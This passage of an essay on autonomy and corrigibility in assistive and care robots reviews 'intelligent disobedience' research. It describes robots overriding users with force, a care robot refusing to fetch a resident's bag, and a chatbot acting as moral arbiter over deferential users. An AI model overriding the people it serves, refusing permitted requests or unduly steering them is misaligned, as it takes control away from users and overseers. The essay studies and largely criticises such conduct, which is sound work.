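Some evidence suggests that older people want this kind of control. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews research in which many prefer a device that waits until they ask for something. Some like exercise reminders but insist on being able to turn them off, and people also want to be able to power the device down and oversee what it tells their doctors. The paper distinguishes four kinds of autonomy: making decisions, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the device, and using it responsibly among other people. Studies of conversational agents for older people's health had covered the first three but not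 the last, which includes use in shared places such as nursing homes, where a robot is most likely to receive orders from several people.

### The case for a robot that disobeys

A system that accepts every stop and every order does its task less well. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that researchers should establish how serious the problem is before deciding whether that loss is worth accepting. In a nursing home, part of the loss would be missed doses.

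Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, make the best-known argument for assistive robots that sometimes say no. Guide dogs already do. A handler whose dog has stalled can tell it to "hop up", meaning move forward, but a trained dog ignores the command if a car is coming. They call this intelligent disobedience. Only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, and it costs over $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place each one, so a robot that could do the same would be valuable. They set out five steps for it:

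1. Keep to standing goals, such as the handler's safety.
2. Work out what the handler wants now.
3. Infer how she plans to get it.
4. Check whether the plan conflicts with the standing goals.
5. Resolve any conflict, by suggesting another route or, if necessary, ignoring the order.

Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in specific, hazardous situations and to use reasonable force to stop its handler. They acknowledge that this may conflict with the handler's autonomy and that it makes the designers accountable for what the robot decides. In a later paper, *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, they also want robots to intervene when there is no immediate danger. For example, they say a powered wheelchair crossing a congested road should slow down even if the user keeps pressing the accelerator.

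The guide dog is a persuasive example, but an easy one. The handler does not want to be hit by a car, and would agree with the dog at once if she could see what was coming. Mrs Lind, however, knows something the robot doesn't, which is that she has a bus to catch. The dog also only withholds its own help, and the handler can let go of the harness. A lifting robot that carries on despite a refusal is holding the person, who can't simply let go.

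In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), including Mirsky and Stone, applied the five steps to a care home. Mohammed, a fictional resident, has respiratory problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

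The tone is kind, but the robot withholds a man's own bag because it guesses what is in it. Paster and colleagues criticise the example themselves. The bag might contain a phone. The method assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. It also gives no guidance for when several people want different things. These limits are serious in a nursing home, where residents and staff often disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A better robot would bring the bag and remind him that he can't smoke indoors.

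Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is more cautious about where such robots belong. It ranks disobedience on six levels, from a machine that cannot override anyone to one that might reject its whole mission. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3. Mirsky finds level 3 mostly in navigation, where goals are clear and sensors give quick feedback. In surgery, education and mental health, goals are complicated, feedback comes late, and social and ethical concerns are a reason for machines to err towards compliance. Most personal care is more like those fields than like crossing a road. Mirsky also wants humans, specifically the designers, to keep ultimate control.

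Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish orders to do something from orders to stop. A robot can refuse to walk its user into traffic or hand her a second dose of a sleeping pill, and still let go of her arm or leave the room when she tells it to. Corrigibility requires the robot to obey orders to stop, while most good examples of intelligent disobedience involve refusing orders to do something. The fall alert remains a hard case because "don't call anyone" is an order to stop, and obeying it could kill someone.

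### Overriding people who never say no

*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same conflict in AI systems that only talk and are designed to help people flourish as well as avoid harm. It asks when such a system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term good, resist what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define that good: the user, her community, the company or a democratic institution. It describes these challenges as underexplored. Care law provides part of an answer because it specifies who may decide about a wash or a tablet for someone who lacks capacity. It offers much less guidance on whether a companion robot may urge its owner to phone her sister.

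*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an AI acted as a moral arbiter of people's private lives, including their spending, dating, careers and substance use. In conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges, it told users what they "should" and "must" do and did not steer them back to their own values. The users had asked for these judgments. They kept checking whether something was okay, and replied "you're right" or "I'll do it".

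They never objected, so none of them needed a stop button. An older woman who lives alone with a talking companion could fall into the same habit, and the company's records would show a satisfied customer who accepts most suggestions. The definition from Carey and Everitt fits her case better than the off-switch game does, because under it the system also must not influence her inappropriately. If Mrs Lind asks such a companion whether she may skip her diuretic, it could ask what she has planned for the day and offer to put her through to the nurse.
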